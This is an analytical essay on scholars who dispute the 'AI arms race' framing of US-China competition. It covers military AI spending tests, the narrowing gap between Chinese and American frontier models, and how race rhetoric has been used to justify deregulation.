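# Scholars who reject the "AI arms race" framing

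## Is competition over AI an arms race?

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe international competition over artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China, as a race or an "arms race" that one side must win. People have used this race framing for opposite purposes, as Paul Scharre shows in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 2015, a group of AI researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in an open letter against autonomous weapons. In 2020, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, used almost the same words to warn against falling behind China. The race framing has since become American policy. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made dominance in that race its main goal.

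Some scholars of AI policy think the arms-race framing is a mistake, but for different reasons. Heather Roff's "The frame problem" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2019) concludes that the language is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, concludes that China was weaker in AI than Washington feared, and that fear of China was therefore a poor reason not to regulate American companies. "The Manhattan Trap" (December 2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, addresses those who want the United States to be first to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It concludes that a race to build it would defeat its own purpose.

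Critics of the "AI arms race" framing may claim that the label misdescribes the competition, that using it makes matters worse whether or not it is accurate, or that racing would be unwise even if it is accurate. None of these claims implies the others, since a label can be wrong without doing harm and governments can have good reason to stay out of a real race. Roff argues that the label is wrong and that using it does harm. Toner, Xiao and Ding dispute China's strength and the argument against regulation that relies on it, which is compatible with there being a race that the United States is winning. Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises for the sake of argument, see real analogies with arms races, and argue only that racing is unwise.

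The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that the AI situation is not clearly an "arms race", by which she means that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view. Her conclusion is close to Katzke and Futerman's, though she words it somewhat like Roff.

### Roff's objection

Roff describes a competition between countries in AI research, adoption and deployment, across all sectors of several economies as well as in warfare, and says that this "is not really an arms race". John Mecklin quotes this passage in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, which introduces Roff's article. AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are civilian. Roff also proposes the shorthand "AI +", because AI is usually one component of a larger system. For example, a drone also needs an airframe, a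 motor, a radio and perhaps a warhead, and its image-recognition software might sort parcels equally well.

Other writers make the same point by calling AI a general-purpose technology, which a whole economy can use and which brings more benefit the more widely people adopt it. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, observes that nobody talked of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

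This objection to the word "arms" seems right, but it does not make the stakes any smaller, and may make them larger. Scharre, who agrees with Roff about the label, recalls what happened to countries that industrialised late. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their national product per head while Russia's grew by 7 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Chris Demchak, a cyberspace scholar who wrote for the same issue of the *Bulletin* as Roff, also denied that AI had started a new arms race, but saw an accelerating contest between China and the United States that could upset the existing global order.

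Roff also argues that framing the competition in military terms risks policies that "could escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict". In December 2019, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, calling the framing "both wrong and counterproductive" and warning that it would make the two countries less willing to share data and software for common problems such as pandemics. These are predictions about how governments will behave, and they need their own evidence. Whether the label is accurate is a separate question and easier to check.

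### A test of the label

In security studies, an arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rival states in response to each other. Scharre uses a measurable definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under this definition, military spending must grow abnormally fast in at least two countries at once, because of their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The countries must also be roughly comparable in capability and have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Defence spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race, according to Wallace, it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.

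Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparability and interdependence, but not the one about military spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that American military research on AI came to $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. AI spending could grow very fast from that small share, but Wallace's test is about total outlays, and doubling the AI spending would raise the total by less than 1 percent. Scharre was still making the argument in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI took roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and that the real contest was over which military could adopt it well.

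The American figures then changed a great deal. In April 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, published its request for fiscal 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

- $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them
- $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure
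- $2.4 billion for a mostly classified programme of "AI-enabled deterrence"
- $0.5 billion for other AI projects

Together that is about 7 percent of a proposed budget of $1.45 trillion, ten times the share that Scharre cited.

Some of that tenfold rise comes from counting different things. The drone money includes $13.5 billion for logistics and $14.4 billion for shooting down enemy drones, and a drone may contain little AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that the drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled. Counting only the three AI items and the $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous systems work together gives a total of $53.4 billion, or a little under 4 percent, which is still about five times the 2020 share.

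For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The comparable request for 2027 is about $74 billion. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is in charge of much of this work, received $225.9 million in 2026, and the 2027 request for it is $54.6 billion. The whole defence budget would rise by about 42 percent, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), which is far beyond Wallace's threshold. That rise implies a 2026 total of a little over $1 trillion, so the autonomy and AI money alone could add close to 10 percent. The argument that military AI is too small to matter therefore no longer works for the Pentagon's request.

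The Pentagon may not get the money it requested, however. It put all $102.5 billion into a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. In November 2026, Michael Rainey described the full request as a long shot in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's own bill, shows $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Even $3 billion would be thirteen times the group's 2026 funding. But the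 whole bill comes to nearly $1.1 trillion, which represents single-digit percentage growth. This is a rough estimate because the bill also covers intelligence agencies.

It is also unclear how long the surge would last. The drone money is meant for several years, as is the $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to MeriTalk. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) raises the possibility that the surge will be limited to 2027, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems a one-time investment. Sydney Freedberg's *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026) reports that, if the package fails, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, would consider buying fewer expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous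 ones. On Wallace's definition that would be modernisation, because a state is not in an arms race when it swaps one kind of weapon for another within a budget growing at a normal rate.

Wallace's test requires spending figures for two countries, and China's spending is much harder to measure. China's official defence budget rose by 7 percent in 2026, to about $277 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). That growth is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his rate for an arms race. Outsiders believe that China spends more than it publishes. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites a Pentagon estimate from 2025 that the true figure may be 32 to 63 percent higher. But higher spending does not by itself mean faster growth. For China's total to grow by 10 percent while the published part grows by 7, the unpublished part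 would have to grow by something like 15 to 19 percent a year, which is possible but has not been shown.

None of these estimates separates out AI. The best public evidence comes from procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, looking at AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. The requests show that China's military is trying to buy AI for a wide range of functions. They are better evidence of what it wants than of how fast its spending is growing.

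Scharre's conclusion still holds on Wallace's terms, but for a different reason. Scharre's reason in 2021 was that the sums were too small. As of late 2026, the largest American sums are unapproved, and the only Chinese growth rate on record is below the threshold. The American surge also has mixed causes. Officials justify it by citing Ukraine and other recent wars as well as the need to stay ahead of adversaries, while the autonomous warfare group grew out of an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones, particularly for the Pacific. If Congress passed the package and China responded with a surge of its own, the conclusion would have to change.

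Wallace's definition is also only one of several. Scharre notes that other scholars set different thresholds or none, and the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* asserted that "an actual arms race" in AI-powered military technology was already under way. For drones, at least, that claim is no longer far-fetched. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Natalie Oliverio, 2026) reported that Hegseth expects the United States to go from hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems to millions. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Brandi Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he announced a command to bring drone operations together. Roff's "AI +" is useful here, perhaps in a way that Roff did not intend, because an arms race may be beginning in some of the things to which militaries attach AI, even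 if there is none in AI itself.

### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which steps that one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, and so invite a response. The term doesn't depend on a spending threshold or a count of weapons, which suits a technology that consists largely of software. It also explains how both sides can end up worse off without either wanting a fight. Scharre's historical example is the First World War, when fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons, causing more suffering on both sides with no great military advantage for either.

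Scharre warns that armies may automate more and more of their decisions because they fear a faster opponent, and that they may field AI systems before testing them properly. As an example of rushed testing, Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case shows that rushed testing can kill, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry causes the rush, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor.

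Calling the competition a security dilemma instead of an arms race does not settle what a government should do. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response. The security dilemma also fits best when both states mainly want to be safe. A government that announces dominance as its goal, as the US government does in its AI Action Plan, gives its rival reason to think it wants more than safety.

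### Military AI and frontier models

Much of the talk of a race is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, rather than weapons. Competition over frontier models and competition over weapons resemble an arms race in different ways.

| Feature | Military AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Some products, such as attack drones | No, though armed forces can use them |
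| State buyers | Yes | Mostly private money so far |
| Matched build-up | Both militaries are buying, but Chinese sums are unknown | Companies match each other's advances, sometimes within months |
| Finish line | None | None, unless an AI system can make a lead permanent by improving itself |

The row about buyers may change. Lewis could fairly describe the making of AI tools as largely a business competition among dozens of private firms. But the Pentagon's $46 billion request is for government-owned computing infrastructure, including a "strategic training core". If Congress provides the money, the US government will become a very large customer for the same kind of computing that frontier developers need. It would still not be buying a stockpile. Lewis points out that people could measure earlier arms races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, but there is no agreed way to measure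 national strength in AI.

Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that a military AI race has no clear end. The Action Plan compares the AI race with the space race, which had an end everyone could recognise, a flag on the Moon. In military AI, they argue, each side keeps accumulating dangerous capabilities, and the only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival for good, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should say so if that is what they mean by winning.

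Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's progress tends to help whoever is behind. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down, they say, whereas advances in AI spread through published papers, public access to the models and researchers who change jobs. The chip-making example complicates their argument, because frontier models run on advanced chips, and a country that copies an idea within months may still lack the hardware to use it at the same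 scale.

The absence of a finish line counts against the word "race", but hardly against "arms race". Neither the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 nor the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union had a finish line. Scharre describes arms races in general as spirals of spending that often bring little or no net advantage, which is close to what Arbel and Tokson say about AI. Arbel and Tokson's argument does weaken the claim that somebody can win. The exception they discuss is an AI system that improves itself so quickly that rivals never catch up. They doubt that this would happen, while Katzke and Futerman grant that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and argue from that premise.

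Biologists use "arms race" in a broader sense that doesn't require weapons budgets or an end point. Predators get faster, so prey get faster, and after many generations neither has gained on the other. Scharre thinks this sense fits one part of military AI well, the competition in speed. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly. An army that keeps people in charge of each decision may lose to one that does not, so both may automate further than either would like. Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds and have contributed to sudden crashes. Financial regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. No regulator can do that for two armies, so the states would have to set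 any limits themselves.

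## How far behind is China, and is it racing?

Those who want the United States to hurry usually argue that China would benefit from any delay. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned a US Senate hearing that regulation could slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang had also made this argument. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in reply to it.

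They granted that it would be foolish to cripple American companies while unregulated Chinese ones flourished, but denied that this was a realistic danger. They argued that Chinese large language models, the type of text-generating system used in products like ChatGPT, were years behind American ones. Chinese developers relied heavily on American research and chips, and already worked under much tighter limits than American companies. So even if new rules slowed American innovation, which the three doubted, China was in no position to take the lead.

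### The evidence in 2023

Chinese AI researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The three also gave examples of Chinese models that had not lived up to their publicity. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 (parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information). But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and extra parameters do little without more data and computing power. Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it made mistakes in simple maths and translation.

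Ding and Xiao found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese-made chips. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models are not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors", and draft rules from that April would have made developers verify that their training data was true.

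This was reasonable evidence of where Chinese companies stood but weak evidence of how fast they were moving, since several of the examples were already two years old. People in the industry agreed about the gap at the time. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said in 2024 that China was at least two years behind (Fortune, 2024).

### Inventing a technology and adopting it

In September 2023, Ding gave the Senate Intelligence Committee another reason for calm in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. A country can be good at inventing technologies (Ding's "innovation capacity") but poor at spreading them through its economy ("diffusion capacity"). Ding argues that diffusion capacity is often the better guide to long-run growth, and that analysts overrated the Soviet Union because they looked mainly at what it could invent.

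Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion, then averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China averaged 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. Over 85 percent of American companies had adopted cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities but only 29 Chinese ones employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

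Ding limited the argument to economic growth and said that invention may matter more for military power. Most of the measures were several years old, and at least one has changed since. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Chinese models have also spread quickly abroad. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, attributes this to low prices and permissive licences. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, came from Chinese companies, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But popularity with foreign programmers doesn't show that small Chinese businesses are adopting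 AI, which is closer to what Ding was measuring. Ding's later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, still finds a significant shortfall in that adoption.

### How followers catch up

The claim that China was years behind in language models has held up worst. With R1, DeepSeek needed only four months to copy the method of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Chinese companies took longer, up to seven months, to match the ability of the full o1, released in December 2024. On the research group Epoch AI's index of overall capability, R1 scored 139.3, above o1-mini, the smaller model OpenAI released in September 2024 (136.6), but below the full o1 (142.7). DeepSeek's May 2025 update was still just short of the full o1, which Alibaba's Qwen3 had passed by July.

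Arbel and Tokson give examples of leaders helping their followers, going back to 2017. That year Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Companies also learn from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

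Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, alleging more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder.

Toner, Xiao and Ding had anticipated part of this. They compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, and predicted that Chinese progress would probably slow if progress elsewhere did. They thought China would struggle to lead because of this dependence. But a cyclist in a slipstream can stay close to the front, so the same dependence helps explain why the gap shrank.

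### The gap in 2026

Recent estimates of how far China is behind vary a lot, partly because some analysts count months and others compare scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, both count months. Stanford's AI Index compares scores and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage, and a Chinese state newspaper gives a later one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newest figure, in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

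| Estimate | Period | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
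| Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap* | June 2026 | Chinese and American | 6 percent |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Best Chinese and best American | About 3 percent |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 11 to 12 index points |

The gap looks smaller as a percentage than in months. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5 percent. But the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch, so that difference amounted to about six months of progress.

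A month's lag also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag at that pace meant a gap of 3.5 points. At the newer pace it means about 8. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that "the months are denser now". In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, by about 9 points. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months, but the gap was still 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, Chinese companies may have cut their lag in months without coming much closer in ability.

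The gap also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best public American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. But a week later, British and American government testers found in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. This pattern is consistent with distillation, which means training a model partly on a rival's outputs, but does not prove it.

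Together, these estimates suggest that the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind for most of 2026, and closer in some kinds of coding. The claim that China is "years, not months" behind is no longer true, and it was probably too strong even in 2023, because the longest gap Epoch finds from that year onwards is 14 months.

### Chips and censorship

Toner, Xiao and Ding's claims about chips have held up much better. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, writes that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. Kahl cites no source for these figures, but spending figures also suggest an American lead. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years,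 while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan writes for Brookings that the four largest American cloud and data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

A sevenfold advantage in computing power has not produced a proportionate lead in models. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with over a hundred times as much computation as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi came out four months later and scored only 2 points lower. Epoch calls its figure for Grok speculative, but even a large error would leave a large gap in computation. Nearly matching a leading model afterwards seems to take much less computation than building it did.

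Chips still limit what Chinese companies can do with a good model. Moonshot had to suspend new paid subscriptions to Kimi K3, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* attributes this to a chip shortage. The same podcast notes that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has trained a model on domestic chips, so Chinese companies no longer depend entirely on Nvidia. Experts disagree about whether Washington could widen the gap again. An essay for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that closing the loopholes in export controls would give the United States a lead of years, but the Asia Society article points out that the gap narrowed while the controls tightened.

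Censorship and regulation mattered less than the 2023 article suggested they might. Chinese rules delayed public releases, but not for long. According to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, the first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, but the number of approved models later grew to 117. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that the best Chinese chatbots were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship.

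This counts against Toner, Xiao and Ding's premises but supports their conclusion. If Chinese companies could catch up under heavier rules than American ones faced, regulation is less crippling than Altman feared. The comparison is loose, because complying with rules about political speech is different from complying with rules about safety testing. Still, anyone who cites China's progress as a reason not to regulate has to explain why China's own regulations didn't prevent it.

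In his 2023 testimony, Ding repeated the "years, not months" claim and predicted that the American lead would endure. It has, though by a much smaller margin. Toner's emphasis has changed more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, she still stressed the weakness of Chinese chipmaking, and dismissed the idea that China could match a huge American sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates as "totally disconnected from the reality of what they can do". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites her August 2026 interview with the *New York Times* for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. This case for calm differs from the one she made in 2023 because it does not require China to be far behind.

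### What China is trying to do

China could be close behind the United States without pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the race for nuclear weapons. Chan also thinks Chinese policymakers are taking a different approach from the American one.

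Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) the company's primary objective, according to a report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues cite that report as evidence against their own reading.

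Chinese AI companies can be ambitious without expecting to win. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 percent, as Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

The best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is probably that Beijing has let Moonshot and DeepSeek release their strongest models openly. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop them. This evidence is only suggestive, because a country that is behind gains from openness and could end it after catching up, and because a secret state programme would leave few public traces. As of late 2026, the evidence supports close commercial competition and some companies with very large ambitions,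 but not a Chinese government sprint to superintelligence.

### Does the size of the gap settle anything?

How far behind China is does not show whether it is racing. Chinese companies could stay within months of the frontier just by copying well, whatever their government wants. A country that is far behind can also be racing, as the Soviet Union was throughout the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

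Arguing for regulation on the grounds that China is far behind is also risky, because the gap can close. After Kimi K3, Fortune suggested that the surprise might lead Washington to loosen its controls on American companies, or might encourage those who want to hold back China's AI industry. Someone who accepted regulation only because China was years behind would now have a reason to oppose it.

How much a regulation would reduce the American lead depends much more on what the rule does. Suppose a law held back every new American model for 30 days of safety testing. The delay would use up about 4 percent of a two-year lead, or about 17 percent of a six-month lead. But the developer could keep training its next model during those 30 days, so the delay would not grow with each release. Chinese companies that learn from released American models would also have to wait longer to copy them. A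 rule that slowed research itself could reduce the lead more, because the lost time might accumulate, although followers who depend on American research would lose some time too.

These calculations assume that a month's lead is worth about a month's progress. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself, so that a short lead could become permanent, would value the same 30 days much more.

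## Does talk of a race help to create one?

A false description of AI competition could become true if enough people acted on it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. But they also wrote that the talk partly reflected real rivalry. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

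Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that warnings about China meant for officials in Washington also reach Beijing. If Chinese leaders came to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subordinate, they would have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up or to try to stop everyone else. Americans would then take either reaction as proof of the original warning. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They think it can create a security dilemma, because each country's extra investment looks aggressive to the other. Roff makes the same prediction more briefly when warning about escalation.

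For the prediction to come true, several things have to happen in order:

- American politicians and companies describe AI as a race with China.
- The United States speeds up or drops safeguards as a result.
- China sees this as hostile and responds in kind.
- Americans treat the response as proof that they were right.

Nobody disputes that the talk exists. Most of the difficulty lies in the phrases "as a result" and "in kind".

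### Who promotes the race story

In "When the chips are down" (April 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to seek policies it wanted. They compare what executives and lobbyists said about China with what they were asking for at the time. Lu draws heavily on that work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

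Technology companies and investors have cited competition with China when opposing various restrictions on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the US government on its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training data.

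Some of those who promoted the idea of an AI race also profited from the policies they recommended. Alexandr Wang's company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. According to Transformer, the fund is worth over $1.5 billion.

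According to Transformer's history, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

All this is good evidence of motive, but people with a financial interest in a claim may still believe it, and it may still be true. Werner finds a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Companies with opposite interests also describe AI as a race. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that the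 article credits with shaping the Biden administration's views on China.

In "The most dangerous fiction", first circulated in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a race to lasting dominance could become self-fulfilling. This argument is narrower than an objection to race talk in general, since someone could accept it and still think that American and Chinese companies compete fiercely for customers.

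### From talk to policy

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a line about a race for "global dominance", then calls for less red tape and for federal safety frameworks to drop their references to climate change, misinformation and diversity. Those deletions would do little to help the US beat China, so the administration seems to have used the race partly to justify things it wanted anyway.

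The end of Joe Biden's executive order on AI raises the same doubt. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung" American companies. But R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day it came out.

Pete Hegseth, an official with power over safety standards, has provided clearer evidence by giving the race as his reason for accepting less safety. When he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not do what people want.

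*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri finds it in both American parties and in companies' advice to the government. Google, for example, asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on national security grounds. The argument does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI said that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law.

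Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips. In July 2023 Chinese regulators had softened their draft rules on generative AI, dropping a blanket requirement for advance licences and an unrealistic demand for truthful output. They kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because Beijing makes policy in private. The changes could reflect a fear of losing a race or simply a wish to help a new industry grow.

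Abiri's main argument is that giving up oversight would make a country less safe by its own standards, because any lead gained would be brief while dangers such as easier access to biological weapons would remain. If he is right, race talk can do harm at home regardless of how China reacts.

Race talk might also encourage a race by shifting public opinion, but an early experiment found little sign of this. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead of China, and others read warnings that a race could lead to catastrophic war. People generally agreed, though weakly, both with investing more in military AI and with co-operating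 with China, and the extra messages barely changed their preferences. Since even the comparison group read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase itself. We can also learn little from it about officials, who are the main audience for the lobbying.

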